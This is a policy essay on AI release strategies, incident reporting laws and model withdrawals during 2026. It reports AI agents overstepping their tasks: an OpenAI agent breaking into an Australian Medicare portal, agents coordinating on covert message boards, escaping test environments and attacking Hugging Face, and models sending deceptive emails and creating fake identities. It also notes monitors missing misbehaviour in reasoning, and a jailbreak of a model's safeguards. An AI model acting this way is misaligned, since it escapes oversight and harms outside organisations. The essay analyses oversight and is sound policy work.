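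Smaller efforts had already given some warning. Around 2020, Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested its technology with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She told the newspaper that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." In 2024, OpenAI and MIT ran a month-long study of 981 people and surveyed more than 4,000 users. The people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though this doesn't establish which caused which.

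GPT-5 was less validating than GPT-4o, and psychiatrists who compared the two found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems. Public exposure probably made OpenAI act faster, but a much smaller release could have shown the company that vulnerable users were at risk. When the safer model arrived, some users felt that they had lost a friend, so the extra time in wide use had also made some people dependent on the older model.

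### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its new model Claude Mythos Preview from the public because it was so good at hacking. The model could find flaws in software and write the code to exploit them, as Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported. Instead, Anthropic gave it to organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic's page for the programme, *Project Glasswing*, lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among the launch partners.

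Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a May 22 update, reports that after about a month, some 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic also learned that the main difficulty was now getting flaws fixed rather than finding them. It used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers checked 1,752 of the vulnerabilities the model rated high or critical and confirmed that 1,587 were real. But of about 530 serious ones that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, only 75 had been patched, partly because the reports were recent and partly because the maintainers, often volunteers, were short of time. Some asked Anthropic to slow down.

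This is the strongest case for limited release. Fifty partners were enough to reveal a problem that affects the whole software industry, and giving the model to millions more people wouldn't have fixed it. A wider release would have sent more reports to the same overworked maintainers and given some attackers access to the model. The figures come from Anthropic, though, and nobody knows how many of these flaws attackers would otherwise have exploited.

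Limited release was much less useful for learning about misuse. Trusted partners can reveal whether safeguards interfere with honest work, but they have little reason to try to defeat those safeguards. Anthropic wrote in May that no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe harm from such a model.

It also left most defenders out. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project, but estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the most advanced tools (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). A few hundred partners can identify the problem, but they can't repair everyone else's systems.

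A narrow release has a mixed effect on dependence. An order to stop using a model, like the one the US government issued in June 2026 for Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, disrupts far fewer people if only 200 organisations have the model. But Olson's argument about small groups suggests that 200 organisations, including some of the world's largest companies, could organise to protect their access much more easily than 200 million chatbot users could.

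### How long a head start lasts

A limited release can prepare people for a capability only if that capability stays uncommon for a while. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue that there may be such a period, which they call a "governance window". During this window, a few large organisations are well ahead, so rules can be more targeted, and trusted organisations can gain experience with powerful models and design safety procedures before such models are widespread. This is close to Toner's adaptation buffer, but Gundlach and colleagues derive their window from a model of AI training.

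They start with a standard relationship between computing power (C) and a model's loss (L), which measures how badly it predicts text:

L = A·C^(−α) + L₀

Here L₀ is the error that no amount of computing can remove, and α is about 0.155, so each doubling of computing power helps less than the last. One developer spends $1,000 on training every year, while the leader starts with the same budget and multiplies it by about 3.6 annually. Because chips and algorithms also improve, the small developer's effective computing power grows about 3.9-fold a year and the leader's about 14-fold.

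With these numbers, the leader's advantage in loss peaks after a little over three years. It then shrinks, even if the leader keeps outspending everyone else, because the leader has less and less error left to remove. By the tenth year, the advantage is less than half its peak.

The model gives a reason to expect a window but is a poor guide to its length. A small difference in loss could matter a lot in a contest between attackers and defenders. Gundlach and colleagues are also uncertain whether their result applies to models that learn by trial and error instead of imitating human text, and developers now get many of their improvements from trial-and-error learning. Their real-world data on models of a fixed size was inconclusive, and the gap may even have been growing.

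A more direct estimate comes from Anthropic, which in June 2026 expected many other AI companies to have models comparable to Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. Maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw the model had found in open-source code, so the partners could fix a lot before then. It's much less clear that hundreds of thousands of organisations could.

Gundlach and colleagues call the window a double-edged sword, because small groups can also use it to accumulate power and influence. How much others learn during the window depends on whom the leading companies give access to.

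### Keeping models internal

A developer could choose not to release a model outside the company at all. Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believed their companies' most powerful internal models could be released safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all.

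Internal use has advantages. No outside customer depends on the model, and criminals can't open an account. Staff use alone can also reveal serious failures in time to repair them, as it did with the long-task model that OpenAI paused.

But an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Unreleased models have caused serious safety incidents, including an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

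Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) predicted in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, an Apollo Research report, that companies would increasingly have reasons to release less. A model that can automate AI research may be worth more to its developer as a researcher than as a product, and secrecy makes it harder for competitors to catch up. They worried in particular that a model secretly pursuing its own goals could influence the development of its successors undetected, or that a company could gain so much power from rapid internal progress that it threatened democratic institutions before governments knew what was happening.

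Something like this arrangement already exists in a milder form. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a "Model 2" that appeared to be more powerful than its best public model and that it had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Staff used it heavily for coding, longer autonomous tasks and generating data. Anthropic was less confident in its risk assessment than before, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in capability. Outsiders knew this only because Anthropic chose to publish a report.

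Keeping a model internal may not prevent dependence on it. If a company's researchers rely on the model for most of their work, the people who would have to switch it off would also lose the most by doing so. A public release spreads the dependence more widely, but it also lets people with no stake in the company's next model notice problems.

Outside scrutiny doesn't require a public release. Stix and colleagues recommend that companies tell government agencies about a model's capabilities and safety measures before using it internally, and that dedicated bodies oversee that use. Makers of new pesticides and chemicals already face comparable checks during research. Stix and colleagues also examined over 20 passed and proposed legal texts from the US and the EU, and found that "deploy" in most of them could be read to cover more than a public or commercial release. Governments may therefore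 need fewer new laws than one might expect, though a law that could be read to cover internal use is much weaker than one that explicitly imposes duties on it.

Inspectors could provide many of the technical lessons, but the public would have less firsthand experience for judging AI policy. Mills describes a compromise in which companies keep their strongest models to themselves and sell narrower products for business, science and mathematics. This would keep the most dangerous abilities away from attackers. But customers could come to depend on these products as much as on a general model, while learning very little about the model behind them.

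## Whether incidents lead to better oversight

Wide release and inspectors improve control only if news of a failure reaches people who can act on it. Someone has to detect the failure and report it, someone has to work out its cause, and a developer or government then has to change a safeguard or a rule. If each of these four steps succeeded 70% of the time, fewer than a quarter of incidents would lead to a change.

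Improving the steps that already work well achieves little. Suppose three steps each succeed 90% of the time and the fourth only 20%, so that about 15% of incidents lead to a change. Making the first three perfect would raise this to 20%, while doubling the success rate of the fourth would raise it to 29%.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an AI agent at OpenAI broke into a web portal belonging to Services Australia, the government agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The portal provides statistics on health spending, which the agent had been told to research. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from another Australian body, it found a way to run commands on the portal's server without an account or password. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026)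 reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister presented to parliament.

| Date (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| August 12 | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach, after a review of billions of past evaluation and training runs | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, at an address for security tips from the public | 83 |
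| September 11 | The agency's staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
| September 15 | The agency confirms that the vulnerability exists | 88 |
| About September 19 | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials learn of the breach | 92 |

Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on September 24 and complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell the government. But the longest delay was probably in detection. Up to 54 of the 92 days passed before OpenAI knew what its agent had done, and at least 29 more passed before it told anyone in Australia. Legal reporting deadlines usually run from the day a company discovers an incident, so a 15-day deadline would have shortened the three months by about two weeks, and a 72-hour deadline by just under four weeks.

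The Australian government didn't detect the breach either. On July 24, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, published a notice about OpenAI models that had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. At that point, nobody in the government knew that an OpenAI agent had broken into the Medicare portal five weeks earlier.

The harm was small. The government found no access to personal information, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, described the data as not particularly sensitive. The argument for deployment relies on small incidents like this one to serve as warnings. However, the agent was internal, so this warning didn't depend on selling a model to the public.

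### What OpenAI noticed and what it disclosed

By October 16, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). The best documented case is the Hugging Face attack. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) summarises a talk two OpenAI researchers gave about it. In early May, agents in an evaluation of an unreleased model were struggling to finish their security tasks under the normal restrictions and began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The notes grew into a kind of message board, where agents shared partly finished attacks and divided up the work.

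OpenAI's staff didn't notice the message board for weeks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The agents then broke out of their test environment and reached the internet. Staff spotted that escape and cleaned up the affected system, but the agents escaped again two days later, unnoticed. OpenAI shut them down only after they had broken into Hugging Face in July. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation, who said OpenAI didn't notice the attack until well after the threat was over and the FBI knew about it.

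Staff did not detect the problem at first, and when they did, their repair failed. They had removed the damage from the first escape but evidently not its cause.

OpenAI also didn't disclose everything it knew. From mid-May, its agents had made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German-language coding forum, which they used to communicate. The public learned of this from outside researchers. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it hadn't disclosed the case because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared". ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that independent investigators then found the agents had used ten more websites in much the same way.

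OpenAI's reason makes some sense if disclosure is meant to describe each new kind of failure once, since a tenth similar case adds little about how agents misbehave. But that tenth case is important evidence of how often they misbehave and whether the last fix worked. A regulator deciding whether to restrict a model would probably want to know both. OpenAI conceded that it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents, and in September it announced a framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing them.

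The analysis of causes went better. On August 26, OpenAI published its findings on the Hugging Face attack, and two independent firms published their own reports, though some matters remained undisclosed (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Publicity also helped to reveal a shared cause at two other companies. In August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a safety test. Irregular, the security company whose configuration error had given the model internet access, said the error was the same type that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. Without these disclosures, each company might have treated its own case as a one-off.

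Sometimes researchers can't fully explain an incident. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. These actions included creating fake identities on the software site GitHub and sending deceptive emails. Nolan reports that researchers still didn't fully understand why the models had turned from the test environment to real targets. The institute responded by building new network controls and live monitoring. This is a reasonable response, since such safeguards can work even if nobody understands why the models misbehaved, but it leaves developers with little to correct in the next model.

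Detection may also become harder. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had found that the written reasoning of its Astra model reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour than before. If the trend continues, monitors that read this reasoning will miss more. The count of 19 is therefore a minimum, and it could fall because agents behave better or because OpenAI detects less misbehaviour.

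### What the law requires

Bengio and colleagues found that most risk management by AI companies was still voluntary in early 2026. However, a few jurisdictions had begun to require parts of it by law. Three laws deal with incidents involving the most advanced models.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | To whom | How soon | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers that have used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model | "Critical safety incidents" | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
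| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of the most advanced models | Serious safety incidents | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" | Serious incidents and possible remedies | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |

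A European code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, makes the last deadline more precise. It gives a company two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

The Act also requires makers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report incidents. But a 2026 amendment postponed the rules for those systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For now, the reporting duty applies mainly to developers of the largest general-purpose models.

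The American laws probably don't cover the incidents at OpenAI. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune that the US transparency laws passed so far wouldn't apply. Under SB 53, loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face or Services Australia. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's lawyers could plausibly argue that a secret message board doesn't meet that standard.

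The European code comes closer because it names cybersecurity breaches. It's less clear whether the duty covers a model that the developer hasn't yet put on the European market.

This gap makes it much harder to learn from incidents before they become disasters. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) divide loss of control into three degrees. In a "deviation", an AI system causes some harm but people can contain it fairly easily. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is hard to contain, and "strict" loss of control is permanent and could mean human extinction. The Medicare and Hugging Face breaches were apparently deviations. A law that requires reports only of bounded or strict loss of control will produce its first report when the harm is already hard to contain.

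A very broad definition of loss of control could bring a regulator millions of useless reports. One US Senate bill, for example, includes any scenario in which an AI system acts contrary to its instructions, which models do constantly in trivial ways. Stix and colleagues worry that a vague definition can lead people both to raise false alarms and to miss early warnings. A workable rule might cover any case in which a model gains unauthorised access or evades its developer's monitoring, whether or not anyone is hurt.

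The number of reports filed under these laws is not yet public. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized annual summary starting in 2027. A low number in the first summary would be hard to interpret, because companies may have had few incidents, failed to notice them, or decided that the definition didn't apply.

SB 53 does provide some information about internal use, because large developers must regularly send the state government summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models that only their own staff use. But a company's own summary is much weaker than an inspection. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, called voluntary reports insufficient and wants mandatory reporting combined with the power to investigate serious incidents. The power to investigate may be more valuable, since companies can't report incidents they haven't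 noticed.

### What voluntary databases miss

Several organisations collect reports of AI incidents but have no legal power to require them. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that draws on news articles. Its entry on the Hugging Face attack, *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), is an AI-generated summary. It describes break-ins at Hugging Face and another company, Modal, but also states that no agents left OpenAI's network. Perhaps the agents ran on OpenAI's computers throughout and attacked the other companies from there, but the summary doesn't explain this. Researchers can learn from this kind of entry that an incident happened, but not much about why.

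METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is more useful for studying control. It grades each incident by how far the agent overstepped its task and how much it deceived people. The four levels of the scale reflect how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the behaviour. METR leaves out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, which would make agents look worse than they are in normal work. Companies shared two incidents with METR anonymously, so confidential reporting is at least possible.

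But METR relies mostly on public reports, many of which have too little detail to grade with confidence, and it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies concealed or never caught. This probably biases the record, because companies have the most reason to hide the worst incidents. A careful company can also seem more dangerous than a careless one because it searches harder for incidents and publishes more of what it finds.

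The databases also don't show how many tasks agents performed. If recorded incidents rise from 20 to 40 in a year while agents go from 10 million tasks to 100 million, the rate of incidents per task falls by 80%. Without the number of tasks, a reader can't tell this apart from a year in which agents became twice as likely to misbehave. Developers have task counts for their own models, so a law could require them to report those counts along with incidents.

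### The comparison with aviation

People who want better incident reporting for AI often cite aviation. In December 1974, the crew of a TWA flight approaching Washington misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, and the plane hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines flight had narrowly missed the same mountain on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach other airlines.

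The US aviation regulator responded in 1976 with the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, controllers and mechanics report near misses to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines and removes names before sharing anything. In return, the regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, with exceptions for crimes and accidents. NASA has received more than two million reports. An independent board investigates accidents, and the regulator can order every airline to fix or ground a type of aircraft.

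This system would have helped with some of the failures in 2026. An engineer who knew about the wiki edits in June could have reported them without asking OpenAI's permission, and Anthropic and Meta could have learned earlier that they shared a problem in their test environments.

Other parts of the comparison are weak. A pilot who almost hits a mountain usually knows it, whereas OpenAI's staff took weeks to notice that its agents were cooperating. Anonymity is also harder to protect. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of leading AI companies, so a description of an unreleased model's behaviour could identify the company and perhaps the engineer.

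Aviation investigators also study machines that change slowly. Airlines may fly the same part for another 20 years after investigators find a fault in it, so a repair will protect passengers for all that time. OpenAI has recently replaced its main model every two or three months, so a model may be obsolete before an investigation ends, and the findings will then be useful only if they apply to its successor. Investigators can usually trace a crash to a mechanical fault or a human mistake, but experts can inspect every number in an AI model and still not know why it attacked a real website.

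The institutional differences are the easiest to fix. A legislature could protect engineers who report incidents and give an independent body the power to examine logs and question staff. But aviation took decades and many accidents to build its safety record, and AI developers may have less time.

### Australia's response

After the Medicare breach, Services Australia fixed the immediate problem in September by closing the portal and moving the data to more secure systems. On November 10, less than seven weeks after announcing the breach, Albanese released a rapid review's 18 recommendations and accepted them all. He also announced a regulator to enforce legal standards on every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Australia To Launch AI Safety Regulator After OpenAI's Breach of Government Portal* (2026).

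The Australian review recommends only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) overstates this by presenting mandatory reporting as settled. The recommendation covers misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents by agents, so a law based on it could require reports of near misses that SB 53 leaves out. The review also asks for options for making it an offence to fail to prevent such incidents.

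The Australian government plans to legislate in 2027, and the breach gave it a stronger argument for doing so. This is one of the clearest cases of an incident increasing public control. The increase required little new technical knowledge, since the main lesson was that an agent could carry out such a breach against a government and its developer might not mention it for months. The AI industry may still weaken the bill before it passes. The government also withheld the review's findings, so other countries' security agencies can read Australia's plans but not the analysis behind them.

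OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching its own records. A penalty for failing to prevent incidents could discourage such searches, because a company could be prosecuted for what it finds. Aviation regulators waive some penalties for people who report promptly, and Australia could do something similar for companies.

### The American testing framework

The US government responded to a capability, the hacking skill of Claude Mythos Preview, before it responded to any incident. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, less than two months after Anthropic announced the model in April. This was fast for a government, and the warning came from a limited release.

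Under the order, officials had 60 days to set up:

- a classified process for measuring how good models are at hacking, with the director of the National Security Agency deciding which ones count as "covered frontier models"
- a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners
- a way for developers and the government to choose those partners together.

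Under the order, none of this authorises a mandatory licence for releasing a model. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two of Anthropic's models off the market. On June 26, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and waited until July for approval to launch it broadly. Adam Conner, a technology policy expert, concludes in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework is voluntary in name only. By July, the government was also deciding which companies could use the most advanced models early, according to two people interviewed by CNBC and cited in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026).

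Officials who can act on information about dangerous models now receive it, and they have acted, but few others can learn from what they find. The administration finished its framework for testing AI models in August but hadn't published it as of September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, Conner (2026) found in *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for the legal site Lawfare, that the public still didn't know which models the framework covers, who has access to it, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could limit what others learn, because the UK's AI Security Institute has done some of the most informative public tests of American models.

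Nolan's sources describe only part of the framework. It reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, without clearly defining either condition. It appears to leave out open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released. During a review, the developer's staff would have only limited access to the model.

Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into power stations would help attackers. But De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, notes that the government has long published the thresholds for its export controls, such as the length of an encryption key, and classified only its assessment methods. It could do the same for AI models. She also reports that the administration told its Center for AI Standards and Innovation to stop publishing its assessments of models.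 If so, the arrangement has left outsiders knowing less than they did before the order.

The framework probably wouldn't have caught the breaches at Hugging Face and Services Australia. It focuses on what a hacker could do with a model, but in both cases a model misbehaved while working for its developer. The review also starts too late, at most 30 days before a release to partners, when a company may already have used the model internally for months. The order doesn't require incidents to be reported.

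### AI-assisted cyberattacks

Cyberattacks are a fairly direct test of the claim that society adapts to AI by living with it. On November 24, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial models. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen.

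Adapting should be relatively easy here, because defences such as installing software updates promptly and requiring a second proof of identity at login already exist and work largely regardless of which model the attacker uses.

Yet many organisations evidently haven't taken these steps. Security that was tolerable for years can become inadequate without anyone inventing a new attack, because AI lets attackers try more targets. Suppose that attackers try 1,000 organisations a month and get into the 10% that haven't fixed a known flaw, which makes 100 break-ins. If agents let them try 5,000, there will be 500 break-ins a month, and the share of organisations with the flaw would have to fall to 2% to bring the number back to 100.

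The weak security is hard to blame on a lack of warning. Anthropic had described a state-sponsored group's use of Claude Code a year earlier, and the Hugging Face attack was in the news all summer. Security experts have recommended the same basic precautions for much longer. More incidents might frighten some managers into acting, but they would add little to what defenders know. Marles said the Medicare data wasn't behind "a particularly high fence", and Services Australia moved it only after an agent had reached it.

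Three months is a short time to judge adaptation, and a rise in attacks doesn't have to mean an equal rise in successful ones. The centre spotted the trend within weeks, so detection and reporting seem to work better for ordinary cybercrime than for misbehaving agents inside AI companies. The weak step here is the last one, repair, which thousands of separate organisations have to pay for.

Executive Order 14409 offers some help. It calls for a clearinghouse to coordinate the discovery and repair of software flaws, and for easier access to security tools for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. But its only provision on funding directs officials to check whether existing grant programmes have money for developing AI that detects vulnerabilities. Anthropic's partners had already found flaws much faster than volunteer maintainers could fix them, so better detection alone could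 add to the backlog of unfixed flaws.

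## Whether a model in use can be withdrawn

When repairs come too slowly, a developer or a government can still withdraw the model from use. If the pessimists are right about dependence, withdrawal should get harder the longer people have used a model. Three cases give some evidence. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models three days after their release. The Pentagon spent much of 2026 removing Claude from systems that had used it for a year or more. OpenAI had to retire GPT-4o twice because user protests made it reverse the first attempt.

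### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both run on the same model, which is very good at hacking. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against that use. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) recounts that the government applied export controls to both on June 12. Officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 past its safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

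The directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time without specific details of the security concern, and the company disabled both models late the same day, according to Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026). The directive barred access by any foreign national, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

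Customers lost Fable 5, Anthropic's best public model, for 19 days. They kept Claude Opus 4.8 and the company's other older models, so someone who had switched to Fable 5 on Wednesday could switch back on Saturday. Few can have built much around it in three days. The partners who used Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own systems probably lost more. The government let over 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again after two weeks, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, but foreign partners had to wait longer.

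The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding, and blocked requests go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic agreed to give the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and to assign staff to help test them. It also promised to report significant jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards) promptly and to set aside computing power for government research.

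A government can remove a leading model within hours, at least when the model is new and runs on servers the developer controls. It's much less clear that this removal made anyone safer. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the small and much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but if it's right, the government withdrew one model and left several others on sale that could do the same thing. In the earlier calculation, this case would combine a high chance that officials can act with a low chance that they know what to do.

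Anthropic has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attack still requires, and how easily others could discover the technique. The Amazon technique would apparently have scored low on at least the first measure. An agreed scale would give officials a better basis for the next order, but the companies writing it are subject to such orders.

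Anthropic complied but objected publicly. It argued that a narrow jailbreak was no reason for "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people." Hundreds of millions may have had access to Fable 5, but hardly any of them can have come to depend on it in three days. The objection is still a small example of what pessimists expect, because the company cited the size of the release as a reason not to recall the model. Anthropic also wrote that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent legal process.

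Kahn quotes the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, who thought the company had brought the order on itself by describing its product as a munition in press releases. If other developers reach the same conclusion, they may describe the dangers of their next models less frankly, and regulators would learn less about those dangers.

### Claude at the Pentagon

The Pentagon had been using Claude for much longer. US defense and intelligence agencies began using it in 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had Claude Gov, a version for national security work, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 Anthropic won an agreement worth up to $200 million. By early 2026 it was the only AI company with models on the Pentagon's classified systems, and the military was using Claude in the war with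 Iran, mainly to sift and summarise intelligence reports, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*.

The removal began with a contract dispute. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit all lawful uses of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Within days, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label the government had previously used against foreign companies such as Huawei. A March 6 memo gave commanders 180 days to remove Claude from systems including those for nuclear weapons and missile defense. It allowed exemptions only for critical work with "no viable alternative".

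Many staff didn't want to comply. A Reuters report in Air Force Times describes some as "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still building automated tasks with Claude. Developers didn't want to lose the agents they had made to search large amounts of data. Some staff went back to searching by hand, with tools such as Microsoft Excel. Joe Saunders, the head of a government contractor, estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

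The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay moving to a new model in the hope that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. If the move takes a team 400 hours and there is a 40% chance that the order will be dropped first, waiting saves an expected 160 hours. Teams that reason this way leave more of the work until the end. So a withdrawal order is easier to resist if people expect it to be temporary, even if they don't depend heavily on the model.

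A source close to Palantir, the company that hosts Claude inside military networks, told *Scientific American* that it's simple to replace one model with another (*How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*). Everything around the model takes longer, including security reviews, connections to other software and users' habits. Former Pentagon official Lauren Kahn warned that operators had learned from experience which of Claude's answers needed a second look, and for a while they would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones.

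Contractors also had to find out where they were using Claude. General Atomics, which makes military drones, passed the order on to its own suppliers in April (*GA Supplier Notification Regarding Anthropic*, 2026). But a contractor may not know that an application relies on Anthropic's models (Breaking Defense, *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1*, 2026). If a contractor uses 40 software products, and each has a 5% chance of containing Claude, there is an 87% chance that at least one does. The contractor has to ask about all 40 to be sure it has complied.

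The deadline slipped as the order passed down through the department. Hegseth's six months would have ended on August 27, and the 180 days in the March memo on September 2. A nearly identical memo of April 2 restarted the 180 days, which moved the deadline to September 29. The Air Force didn't issue its own one-page order until May 21.

The removal still went faster than Saunders's estimate suggested. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reports that on September 10, a little over six months into the move, Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters it was about 90% complete and would be finished by the end of the month. He didn't explain what the 90% measured. The department may also have moved the easiest systems first, leaving those that depended most on Claude. Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic and had good reason to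 present the move as a success.

It's particularly unclear when Maven, Palantir's platform for intelligence analysis and targeting, stopped using Claude. Rozouvan and Barton reported in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* that a Marine Corps colonel had already announced on March 20 that the corps wouldn't use Claude there. But other services may have continued to use it, so the announcement doesn't give a date for the whole platform. In the Air Force Times report, two people familiar with Maven said that it contained many prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, and one said that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software. In September, Michael said only that all the Maven work had moved "months ago".

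### What the courts decided

Hegseth had used two laws against Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation made under one law, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views. She also blocked the government-wide ban. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation made under the other law by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the case was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

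The appeals court had refused in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case, so the Pentagon could continue removing Claude. The Pentagon had reported that most of the work was done before the appeals court ruled. Anthropic was contesting the penalties more than the loss of a customer. Neither side disputed that the Pentagon could choose its own suppliers, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had repeatedly offered to help remove Claude if the Pentagon preferred another company.

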